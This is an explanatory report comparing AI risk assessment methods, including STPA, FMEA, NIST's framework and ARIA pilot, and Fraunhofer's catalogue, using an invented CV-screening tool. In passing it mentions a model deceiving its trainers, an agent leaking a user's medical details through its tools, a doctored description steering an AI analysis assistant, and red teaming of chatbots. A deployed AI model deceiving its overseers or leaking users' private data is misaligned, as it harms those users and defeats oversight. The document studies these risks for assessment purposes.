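Later researchers have adapted hazard analysis to particular uses. Broccia and colleagues developed their fairness method using recruitment as an example. Three analysts applied it to a constructed case much like the screening tool, in which software ranks CVs and a recruiter can overrule it. They found eight hazards, including gaps in the training data, stereotyped human judgements, and recruiters relying too much on the ranking. A participant in a later discussion suggested requiring two recruiters to compare their views.

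The researchers then studied the actual hiring processes of a machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a Swiss university school with about 150. Human resources staff described the process, and two researchers identified hazards in up to 27% of the steps. Some hazards had nothing to do with software, such as filling jobs through internal routes that outsiders never hear about. The staff considered the hazards relevant and most of the remedies appropriate, but only three people took part, and the researchers did not check whether hiring became fairer afterwards.

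*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails. In its example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts for a user who has booked treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. The functions for reading the calendar, changing it and sending email all work properly, but combining them causes harm.

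The method first restates what each person values as a possible loss. For privacy, the loss is a leak of private information. The next steps are to derive a requirement from that loss, in this case that emails must leave out private details, and then a rule precise enough for software to enforce. A separate program would check every action against such rules before the agent could carry it out. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones, and ask the user about the rest. People who get frequent approval requests start to click without reading, much as the recruiters accept every ranking, so the program would ask only when a decision could cause an actual loss.

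Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a mathematical model of the agent. The checking software quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none with them in any sequence of steps up to a set length. This is stronger evidence than a good score on a sample of emails, but it holds only if the model matches the real agent and somebody has correctly labelled what is private.

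Analysts have also extended FMEA to risks from the most capable models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model that deceives its trainers.

### Letting software do part of the analysis

Hazard analysis takes time, and several groups want software to take over some of it. Senior and Taylor, in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, extend Spyderisk, a tool from the University of Southampton that assesses cybersecurity risks. It works in four steps:

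1. The user draws the system, including its data, software, hardware and people, and enters how far each part can be trusted and how bad each consequence would be.
2. The software compares the drawing with a library of patterns. One pattern is that if training data lose their integrity, the algorithm that learns from them becomes unreliable.
3. It calculates how likely each threat is and passes the result along to whatever that threat could cause. A likelihood rises only if a new cause is more likely than the current one, and the calculation ends when nothing rises any further.
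4. It lists the risks and suggests safeguards.

Senior and Taylor add patterns for accuracy and fairness, which makes Spyderisk a mixed framework. Fairness is an attribute of the data or the processing, and its loss is an event whose effects can spread through the system. For the screening tool, a user could enter low trust in the fairness of the training CVs and trace the effects to the rankings. Better energy records would not prevent those effects. The work is at an early stage, and the software finds only threats that match a pattern in its library. If no pattern covers recruiters who stop checking, the user still has to identify that threat.

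*AI_TAF* (2025) adjusts its risk estimates according to the maturity of the team responsible for each part of the system. A risk manager rates the team on qualities such as ethics, resilience and technical skill. A change in this rating would alter the estimated risk of a ranking model even if the model stayed the same, though a careful team may well make fewer mistakes. The paper calls its scoring "heuristic" and leaves validation to future versions.

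In *A Risk-based Approach to Trustworthy AI Systems for Judicial Procedures*, Mollaeefar, Marchesini and colleagues propose a semi-automated assessment for judges who use AI, based partly on the kind of algorithm involved. They rate neural networks high for accuracy but low for explainability and accountability, and give them no rating for fairness because fairness depends on the data. An assessor who knew only what kind of model ranks CVs therefore could not tell whether it treats women fairly.

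Language models can also help with hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses them to support an STPA of machine-learning systems, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses them to fill in an analysis and link each requirement to the loss it should prevent. They are less dependable at rating failures. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent estimates of severity, occurrence and detection as a limitation of language models and concludes that people need to check them.

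These assistants also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of AI-assisted safety tools as a class. The problems it found include a report issued before errors are resolved and a doctored system description that steers the analysis.

### How far analysts agree

There is little evidence on how much assessors of AI systems agree with each other. Broccia and colleagues had two analysts examine each hiring process separately, which would have let them measure agreement, but the analysts settled their differences by discussion and the paper leaves the reliability of the ratings to later work.

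Medicine has better evidence on the reliability of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and it is discouraging. In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English health trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. According to the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, they reached different conclusions about what could go wrong and how severe it would be.

Individual ratings vary even when everyone rates the same list of failure modes. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre rated 34 failure modes. For 17 of them, the ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on the ten-point scale. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, one person's highest risk priority number (RPN) was 90 and another's was 420. With a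 cut-off of 100, the first person would have flagged no failure modes.

Teams usually resolve disagreements over scores by averaging or by talking until they agree. Both methods produce a single number, but neither shows that a different team would reach the same one. Averaging can also hide a team member's warning. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, individual scores in one group went up to 320, while the highest average was 207.

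STPA avoids disputes about ratings, but its results are consistent only if different analysts find the same hazards. In a comparison with two other systems-based methods, STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate.

Shebl and colleagues then checked the antibiotic analyses against incidents that staff had reported over three years, which is nearly a test of predictive validity. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. The teams' ratings of how often failures happen bore little relation to the reports. The sample is small, and hospital staff do not report every mistake, so the reports are an imperfect measure of frequency, but they are still good evidence that both teams of experts overlooked a common problem.

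Combining separate analyses may help with such gaps. Dallat and Salmon tested a related method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual analysts did poorly, but pooling their results improved validity significantly. Experts also judged that some apparent false alarms might be real risks. An employer could therefore have two teams analyse the screening tool separately and keep every hazard either team finds, which makes the combined analysis less likely to overlook the recruiters.

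## The NIST framework: seven characteristics inside a risk process

A list of attributes can remind analysts of hazards they might otherwise overlook, like those the two hospital teams missed. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework builds such a list into a risk process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, published it in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. Organisations of any size and in any sector can use it voluntarily.

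### How the two approaches fit together

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible. This applies at every stage.
- Map: establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could happen to them.
- Measure: choose ways to test for those risks, and run the tests.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and what to do about them.

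During this process, the assessor looks for seven attributes, which NIST calls characteristics. NIST first proposed eight, according to its *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021). The middle column of this table condenses the definitions in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, and the last column applies them to the invented screening tool.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A question about the screening tool |
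|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it | Do the people it ranks highly suit the job? |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Is anyone in physical danger? (Hardly) |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected changes | Could an outsider steal the CVs? |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs | Do applicants know that software ranks them? |
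| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it reached a result, and what the result means | Can a recruiter see why someone ranked low? |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Does it infer things that applicants did not disclose? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users deal with harmful bias and discrimination | Why does it shortlist 20% of men and 14% of women? |

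NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other six characteristics. Environmental sustainability is not one of the seven, so the energy records that raised the tool's fairness result under VDE's specification could not do so under NIST's framework.

NIST (2025) summarises the framework's definition of risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The consequences can be positive, negative or both, which is closer to the definition in ISO 31000 than to the one safety engineers use. An assessor of the screening tool would therefore record both the hours recruiters save and the women the tool wrongly rejects. This gives a fuller picture, but a large enough saving could seem to justify the harm, even though the harm falls on different people. NIST partly guards against this by telling organisations to prioritise minimising negative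 impacts.

The framework contains no rule for combining results on the seven characteristics. NIST warns that addressing them individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", since improving one can make another worse. It adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Read literally, that statement amounts to the minimum rule, under which the screening tool could be no more trustworthy than it is fair.

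But in the same chapter, NIST tells organisations to balance the characteristics according to the context, and there is nothing to balance if the weakest one always sets the limit. It also notes that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting, and that they rarely all apply. One way to reconcile these statements is to decide first which characteristics matter for a particular use, and then let the weakest of those set the limit. NIST offers no common scale for comparing them, so the sentence is more useful as a warning than as a way to calculate trustworthiness.

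### The screening tool in the risk process

Under the govern function, the employer would make someone responsible for the tool's effect on applicants, with the authority to withdraw it.

NIST's account of bias can help the employer map the risks. It distinguishes three categories, all of which can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Systemic bias could come from the employer's past habit of hiring men. Statistical bias could come from training data with too few women's CVs. Human-cognitive bias covers the way people use a system's output, including the recruiters who accept almost every ranking. An assessor who treated fairness only as a property of the model would miss human-cognitive bias.

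Under the measure function, organisations should start with the most significant risks and document any risks or characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts the framework to general-purpose models, adds that difficulty is no reason to ignore a risk. The employer would at least have to record the missing bias analysis as a gap, but that record alone could satisfy the documentation instruction.

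Suppose the employer does measure it. NIST recommends considering false positives and false negatives, and mentions the option of separate results for different groups. Reviewers who have not seen the rankings could judge a random sample of CVs, and the employer could then check how many of the well-qualified applicants reached the shortlist. These results are invented, and assume equal numbers of well-qualified men and women:

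| Version | Well-qualified men shortlisted | Well-qualified women shortlisted | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool today | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Corrected ranking | 54% | 49% | 51.5% |

The gap between 60% and 45% is much better evidence of unfairness than the gap between 20% and 14%, because it compares people with similar qualifications. The correction would shrink the first gap from 15 percentage points to 5, but it would also find one fewer well-qualified applicant in every hundred.

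At the manage stage, the employer must choose between the two versions or stop using the tool. NIST writes that analysis can show how large a trade-off is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should be able to justify its choice openly. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgement. One employer might tolerate a gap of up to 5 points and switch to the corrected ranking, while another might tolerate up to 20 and keep the tool as it is. If both consulted widely and recorded their reasons, both could say they had followed the framework.

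This flexibility is hard to avoid in a document for every sector, since no single threshold would suit a CV tool, a spam filter and a power station. But it means that a job applicant who hears that an employer follows the NIST framework learns very little about how the employer's tool will treat her. NIST does want a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy a system. If these included women who had applied for jobs there, their objections would probably rule out a limit of 20 points early on.

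### Newman's 150 properties

The seven characteristics are too broad to give developers much guidance in their daily work. In *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, expands them into 150 narrower properties. She groups these by seven stages of a system's life cycle and links each to the relevant parts of NIST's risk process.

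The arrangement by stage suits a problem like the screening tool's, which could have started when the developers chose what the model should predict, when they collected the CVs, or when the employer told recruiters to rely on the ranking. A team that tested only the finished model might find the gap but not which of these choices caused it.

The links to the risk process matter in practice because few teams could examine 150 properties in any depth, so they need some idea of the possible harms to decide where to begin. The extra detail also does not settle where to set thresholds, since a team that replaces "fairness" with ten narrower properties has to choose ten thresholds instead of one.

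### Whether researchers mean the same thing

An organisation that wants to measure one of the characteristics will probably look for a method in the research literature. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) checked whether researchers use NIST's terms as NIST does. The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who tells another that a word does not mean what he thinks it means.

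They took their search terms from the framework. They dropped "valid" and "accurate", which appear in almost any kind of AI research, and added "trust", which left 13 terms. Of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, 322,209 (14%) had at least one of the terms in the title or abstract. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term, 650 in all.

| Term | How the 50 most cited papers used it |
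|---|---|
| Privacy | The vast majority in NIST's sense |
| Resilience | Two-thirds in NIST's sense; about a third on using AI to make something else resilient |
| Reliability | More than half in NIST's sense; about a third on the reliability of other things, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Safety | About half in NIST's sense; the rest on using AI to make other activities safer, such as construction |
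| Security | About half on using AI for security problems; eight in passing, for example in "food security"; the rest closer to NIST's sense |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds technical; about a third on racial or gender bias, or on ways to address bias |

The result for "bias" matters most for the screening tool. In machine learning, "inductive bias" means the assumptions that let an algorithm generalise from examples, and the "weights and biases" of a neural network are numbers it learns in training. Neither term refers to discrimination. Probasco and colleagues describe the split as even in their summary, but in their detailed results the technical use is much more common. Counting papers on "bias" would therefore greatly overestimate how much research addresses unfair treatment.

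Even researchers who mean roughly what NIST means may disagree about the details. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means, while Amazon's definitions are nearly the reverse. Two assessors using different definitions could agree on every fact about a ranking tool and still give it opposite grades for these two properties. *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, a NIST glossary by Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, might help, but nobody is obliged to use it.

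The 650 papers are the most cited, and Probasco and colleagues do not claim that they represent the whole literature. The study also examines only the papers' wording, so it cannot show whether their methods work. On accountability, most of the papers discussed the concept or its importance and did not propose a way to improve it in a particular case, so an employer who wanted to measure accountability would have found little in them to use.

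### The ARIA pilot

NIST has piloted its own measurement method in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven chatbots, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each chatbot took on one or more of three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious ones.

| Task | What the chatbot had to do | What it stood in for |
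|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Protecting private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit a person's diet | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Stating falsehoods with confidence |

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm that an application can do what its developer claims, for example by asking how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, which is more unusual, people use it as they normally would. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that field testing can reveal how people adapt to a system, which a laboratory test with single questions might miss.

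Annotators then judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST asked the field testers whether they trusted the application, but left the answers out of the score, which keeps trust separate from trustworthiness. The score is called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It runs from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST built it:

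1. Convert every answer to a number from 0 to 10.
2. Summarise the answers to each question, usually with an average.
3. Summarise the questions, to get one score from the annotators and one from the testers.
4. Average those two scores for each level of testing. Model testing has only the annotators' score, because its prompts came from a script.
5. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

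The last step is the maximum rule, so good results in the laboratory cannot offset bad ones in use.

NIST published results for three of the applications:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

These scores do not show that the travel assistant is better than the meal planner, because the applications had different tasks. They are more useful for locating each application's problems. Application B did worst with ordinary users, who found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but a developer who had run only the model tests would have seen a fairly reassuring score of 2.29.

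Application C had the opposite pattern. It did badly on the scripted prompts, but its field testers noticed few problems. Greenberg and colleagues give three possible explanations: the users missed faults that the annotators caught, the model handles scripted questions poorly, or the script does not resemble the way people plan meals. The first would be alarming in an application that advises people with allergies, while the third would mean the test was flawed. It is impossible to tell from the pilot which explanation is right. The high score also came from a small sample, which alone determined the overall result under the maximum rule. Averaging the three levels would have given 4.16.

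### How far to trust the ARIA scores

The pilot covered only the first of the seven characteristics, validity and reliability. According to Greenberg and colleagues, the questionnaires and annotation rules were meant to draw out feedback on that characteristic. But NIST matched the individual questions to it only after the testing was over, when it was too late to add a question on anything the set had missed. That leaves some doubt about construct validity. In future, NIST plans to do the matching while writing the questions.

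The scores on one item, whether a chatbot gave superfluous information, may reflect how NIST converted the annotators' answers more than what the chatbots did. All three chatbots scored exactly 4.69 in red teaming, and they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Different chatbots doing different tasks are unlikely to score so similarly.

The annotators' work also shows that a simple rule can be hard to apply. They had to say whether the application had broken a guardrail, either by releasing something it should have withheld or by withholding something it should have released. Of the 741 answers in the annotations that NIST labels "non-calibrated", 185 were yes, 445 were no, and 111 (15%) were "unable to determine". These trained annotators were judging whether a chatbot had spoiled the plot of *Friends*, and they would probably find it harder to judge whether a ranking was unfair.

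Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They advise against using CoRIx to rank models because its scores carry no margin of error and it has not yet been formally validated. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using the programme for oversight or certification. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later versions will let agencies and industries fit the scores to their own tolerance for risk, so the threshold would again be a matter of judgement.

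The design is still promising for a system like the screening tool. Model testers could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. A red team could try to get a weak CV onto the shortlist. In field testing, recruiters would work through a realistic batch of applications, some with deliberately wrong rankings. That would measure how often recruiters catch a mistake, which neither a test of the model nor a review of its documents can do.

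### Evidence that the framework itself helps

ARIA tests applications. It does not test whether organisations that follow the framework end up with less harmful systems, and there is little evidence either way. NIST collects examples of organisations that use the framework, but these do not show how many others ignore it. They also cannot show whether the framework improved the users' systems, because organisations that adopt a voluntary framework may well have been more careful to begin with.

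A more direct test took place at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how the non-profit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner recruited red teamers from the 30 best performers in the ARIA pilot. The red teamers attacked systems from four developers, using six categories of risk. Part of their task was to judge how useful NIST's profile for generative AI was for finding and evaluating risks. A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector, and NIST had released this one three months earlier.

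Testing a framework this way is sensible because the people who have to apply it quickly find out which parts help. But the government never published the study's results, reportedly because of political pressure, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

### The revision

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is still revising the framework and continues to offer version 1.0 for download, according to its main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

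The instruction does not mention fairness or bias, so the seventh characteristic may remain. Its wording could well change, because NIST currently describes fairness as including "concerns for equality and equity". If the new version no longer prompts employers to compare the screening tool's results for men and women, an employer could follow every step and never notice the gap.

NIST is now applying its existing characteristics to critical infrastructure. On 7 April 2026 it announced a profile for the sector, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile will help operators choose risk management practices and tell their suppliers what they require. Its priorities include predictable behaviour, resistance to attack, and systems that fail safely or lose functions gradually. Sheh and Stanley say that the profile will address the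 framework's characteristics, but they do not mention fairness or privacy. This may reflect what matters most in settings such as power stations. A profile can add such sector-specific priorities to the general framework, which leaves each organisation to work out its own.

NIST also launched a programme in July 2026 to test and compare AI models' performance, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety, as Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. On 18 September it published a planning manual for organisations that want to run ARIA-style evaluations. If several organisations evaluated the same application independently, they could provide the first real evidence of whether different assessors give similar scores.

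The vocabulary is changing too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine-learning systems, which is relevant to the characteristic "secure and resilient". The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2023 framework uses "AI", so anyone who repeats the Georgetown study will have to search for both terms.

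## The Fraunhofer catalogue: a risk analysis within each attribute

NIST lets each organisation choose its own thresholds and decide how to balance the characteristics. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for data analysis and AI, leaves many of the same choices open in its AI Assessment Catalog. But developers have to defend each choice in writing, and the assessment ends with a verdict on whether the system is trustworthy.

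The Fraunhofer catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023; German original July 2021), is a mixed framework with six attributes, which it calls dimensions, and a risk analysis within each. It is for developers and the people who check their work, and it covers systems based on machine learning. The assessor examines the whole application in its setting, including the ordinary software around the model. For the CV-screening tool, the assessor would examine the shortlist as well as the model's scores.

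### From possible damage to a verdict

The procedure has eight steps:

1. Describe the application: what it does, what goes in and comes out, how people supervise it, and where nobody should use it.
2. Rate the "protection requirement" of each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could do.
3. Drop the dimensions with a low rating.
4. Analyse the risks in the remaining dimensions, and set objectives that state when the residual risk would be acceptable.
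5. Turn the objectives into criteria, with numbers where possible.
6. Document the measures that reduce or test for the risks, from the training data to daily operation.
7. Argue how far the measures meet the criteria, and judge the residual risk in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.
8. Weigh the dimensions against each other and reach a verdict.

The protection requirement comes from a method that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security uses for ordinary IT systems. For the screening tool, an assessor might rate the dimensions like this:

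| Dimension | Concern | Protection requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The tool affects who gets a job, and may rank women too low | High |
| Autonomy and control | Recruiters see little beyond the shortlist, and rarely depart from it | High |
| Transparency | Rejected applicants do not know why | Medium |
| Reliability | The tool may miss good candidates | Medium |
| Safety and security | Someone could tamper with the rankings | Medium |
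| Data protection | The tool processes thousands of CVs | High |

The assessor cannot skip any dimension here, but could skip fairness for software that predicts machine failures. Reliability can never have a low rating because, as Poretschkin and colleagues point out, random outputs would do just as well if it hardly mattered whether a system's outputs were right.

Environmental sustainability is not one of the dimensions, so the tool's energy records do not count in the assessment. In *The why and how of trustworthy AI* (2022), Schmitz, Akila and colleagues argued that nobody can assess sustainability from the product alone, because it also depends on things like the source of the electricity.

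The fairness rating depends mainly on the harm to the people affected and only marginally on damage to the company's reputation. It doesn't take into account how likely the harm is. This is cautious, because an assessor can't dismiss a serious harm as improbable before looking into it.

A mistaken "low" is more dangerous, because it ends the analysis of that dimension. Poretschkin and colleagues give personalised advertising as an example of a low requirement for fairness. That rating seems right for shoe advertisements, but software that showed job advertisements mainly to men would deprive women of opportunities. A careful assessor would probably rate such software higher, because the written definition of "low" excludes systems that affect people's courses of action, but an assessor who relied on the example might rate it low.

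### Choosing a measure of fairness

Assessors begin the fairness analysis by listing the groups that the tool could disadvantage. They start from the characteristics in Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, such as gender, age, disability and ethnic origin, and add any others that matter for the tool's particular use. The gap in shortlisting rates is a good reason to include women.

The developers then have to write down what fairness means for this tool and which differences in treatment are acceptable. They might allow the tool to favour applicants with a required qualification, but decide that equally qualified men and women should have the same chance.

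Next, developers need a measure of fairness. An appendix lists 19 definitions, and developers who use a different one must explain why. Three of the 19 give very different results for the screening tool. The table uses the invented results from the NIST example and assumes 5,000 applicants of each sex, of whom 1,000 are well qualified.

| Definition | What it compares | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
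| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants who reach the shortlist | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Equal opportunity | Share of well-qualified applicants who reach the shortlist | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Predictive parity | Share of shortlisted applicants who are well qualified | 60% | 64% | 4 points |

If the developers allowed a gap of up to 5 points, the tool would fail on the first two definitions and pass on the third, so developers looking for an easy pass would choose predictive parity.

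They would struggle to defend that choice, however. Predictive parity is calculated only from people on the shortlist, so it doesn't count the well-qualified women the tool left out. Equal opportunity fits the stated meaning of fairness much better. Poretschkin and colleagues make developers define fairness before they choose a measure, which gives the assessor a basis for objecting.

Schmitz and colleagues also leave the size of the permitted gap to the developers. For comparison, they cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends minimum scores for machine translation, on a scale from 0 to 100, of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. Recruitment had no equivalent when they wrote in 2022. They counted more than 20 proposed fairness metrics and found no official statement on which to use for a given application or what result was acceptable.

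### Measures, and what happens after launch

The fairness chapter describes 12 possible measures. Developers can check the training data for bias, give under-represented groups more weight, change what the model learns to optimise, or adjust its outputs afterwards. They do not have to take every measure, but the ones they choose must together be sufficient. Four of the 12 require test results, and developers must report whether the system met its targets. A bad result therefore counts against the system even if it is well documented, whereas under VDE SPEC 90012 good documentation could still earn an A.

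Some of the measures deal with changes after launch. A model that keeps learning may pick up new biases, which Poretschkin and colleagues call model drift. In concept drift, the world around the system changes, for example when a new law forbids insurers to charge men and women different prices. The screening tool's developers would have to say how often they will recheck its shortlists and why that is often enough.

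An application can pass before anyone uses it. The assessor then considers mainly whether the planned checks would be enough. If the employer never carries them out, only a later assessment would reveal this.

The dimension of autonomy and control covers the recruiters. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, from systems that only assist a person to systems that act entirely alone. The screening tool is nominally at the lowest level because recruiters make the decisions, but in practice it largely determines the shortlist. The level alone would be misleading, but the assessor must also consider whether users trust the system too much. Another question is what would happen if someone switched it off. If the recruiters could no longer handle 10,000 applications themselves, the employer depends on the tool more than its level suggests.

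### When a remaining risk is excusable

The final verdict follows these rules, which apply to every dimension with a medium or high protection requirement:

| Residual risks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All are negligible | Trustworthy |
| Some are non-negligible, but none is unacceptable | May be trustworthy, if conflicts between dimensions make those risks hard to avoid |
| At least one is unacceptable | Not trustworthy |

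The protection requirement for fairness is high, but the screening tool has no fairness criterion, no bias analysis and an unexplained gap. An assessor could hardly call the residual risk acceptable, so the tool would fail even if it did well in the other five dimensions.

Suppose the developers now define fairness as equal opportunity, allow a gap of up to 3 points, and introduce the corrected ranking from the NIST example. The remaining gap of 5 points exceeds this limit, so the developers must record the deviation. They could argue that narrowing the gap further would make the tool less reliable, since the correction already causes it to miss some well-qualified applicants. If they had tried several corrections and documented the results, an assessor might accept the argument and judge the tool trustworthy.

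The developers could also excuse the missing bias analysis by saying they never recorded applicants' gender in order to protect their data. Data protection and bias analysis do conflict here, but the employer could avoid the conflict by asking applicants to give their gender voluntarily on a separate form that recruiters never see.

Read literally, the only justification listed in the rules for a non-negligible risk is a conflict between dimensions, so a developer who left one in place merely because removing it was expensive would fail. But the same assessor also decides whether a risk is negligible, and a lenient assessor could pass the developer by judging that it is.

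### Why the result is an argument

VDE SPEC 90012 assigns a fixed score to each answer and gives the screening tool a C for fairness. The catalogue instead produces what Poretschkin and colleagues call a "safeguarding argumentation". For the original tool, an assessor who had the results of the blind review might write that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances, that a gap of more than 5 points would be unacceptable, that the actual gap is 15 points, and that no other dimension required it. The employer can dispute each of these statements separately, which is difficult with a C.

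Poretschkin and colleagues decided against general minimum values because, as with NIST's framework, no single threshold would suit every application. Schmitz and colleagues add that engineers can show by calculation that a building will stand, barring a huge earthquake, but that methods for proving a machine-learning model correct were not yet ready for practical use. They also say that some aspects of trustworthiness, such as how much autonomy a system leaves its users, are hard to express as a number.

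Arguments are harder to compare than scores. For example, the developer of one screening tool might use equal opportunity with a limit of 5 points, while the developer of another uses statistical parity with a limit of 3. Even if both defended their choices well, an employer choosing between the tools would not know which was fairer.

As with VDE's grades, developers benefit from a good result, and they can write the documentation themselves, including the criteria. The assessor can either check only whether the documents are plausible, complete and appropriate, or run independent tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues say give more assurance. Independent tests seem well worth the effort for a tool that affects thousands of applicants.

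Schmitz and colleagues suggest a partial remedy from IT security, where standard profiles specify requirements for whole classes of products. A profile for recruitment software, written in consultation with employers and applicants, could set the fairness measure and the permitted gap for all such products. Assessors would have less to disagree about, and buyers could compare products more easily.

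### Pilots and effort

The institute has tried the catalogue on real systems but has published little about the results. A foreword by Andreas Pinkwart, a former economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, mentions successful first pilots with companies. Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* mentions numerous successful pilots but gives no details. Anna Schmitz offered lessons from the pilots in a talk, but her abstract in *AI Assessment as a Building Block for Operationalizing the AI Act* gives no figures.

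These accounts omit how many systems failed, how many hours an assessment took, and whether two assessors ever examined the same system. The catalogue's structure gives some idea of the effort. Its six dimensions contain 19 risk areas in all, and the fairness chapter alone has 23 numbered items to document, from the protection requirement to the final summary. A small company would probably need weeks to complete an assessment.

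Assessors seem likely to disagree because they have to judge the protection requirement, the choice of measure, the permitted gap and the residual risk. The foreword promises "reproducible and standardized assessment procedures". The procedure is standardised, but the published accounts do not show whether its results are reproducible.

Companies use the catalogue despite the lack of published tests. Fraunhofer IAIS (2025), describing its own work, called it a kind of gold standard in Germany and said that many companies use it and that it has influenced international standards. The institute still distributes the catalogue for free and sells assessments that end in a scientific report, according to its *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*.

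### Applications built on foundation models

The catalogue was written before most companies built products on foundation models, large models that one company trains and many others adapt. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), a white paper from the same institute, applies the catalogue's method to such products. The assessor still starts from a particular application and its risks.

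If the screening tool's developers replaced their ranking model with a language model from an outside supplier, the protection requirement for fairness would stay high and the fairness criteria could stay the same. But the evidence would have to change, because the developers probably could not inspect the supplier's training data. They would have to rely more on tests of the finished tool.

Assessing a product that combines several models takes further work, because the original catalogue lets an assessor examine each model separately but does not cover how they interact. If one model summarised the CVs and another ranked the summaries, both might look acceptable alone even though the first left out details the second needed to judge women's experience properly.

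The institute has also addressed risk management after launch. A 2026 white paper by Fink, Helmer and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI Operations*, is about building quality and risk management into the routine running of machine-learning systems. For the screening tool, this could mean that software automatically repeats the fairness tests whenever the developers retrain the model.

### The MISSION KI standard

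Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) announced that the catalogue would be one of the foundations of MISSION KI, the federal project behind the voluntary standard for low-risk AI. The project ran from May 2023 to December 2025 under acatech, Germany's academy of engineering sciences. According to VDE, the project's partners included Fraunhofer IAIS, VDE itself, the consultancy PwC and the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab.

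The standard combines the catalogue's protection requirement with VDE's fixed descriptions and letter grades. As in the catalogue, reliability always matters, and the importance of the other dimensions depends on the use. The OECD gives the example of AI that distributes electricity. Non-discrimination matters little there because the decisions depend on technical data, but transparency matters a lot because operators and regulators need to know why the system sent power where it did.

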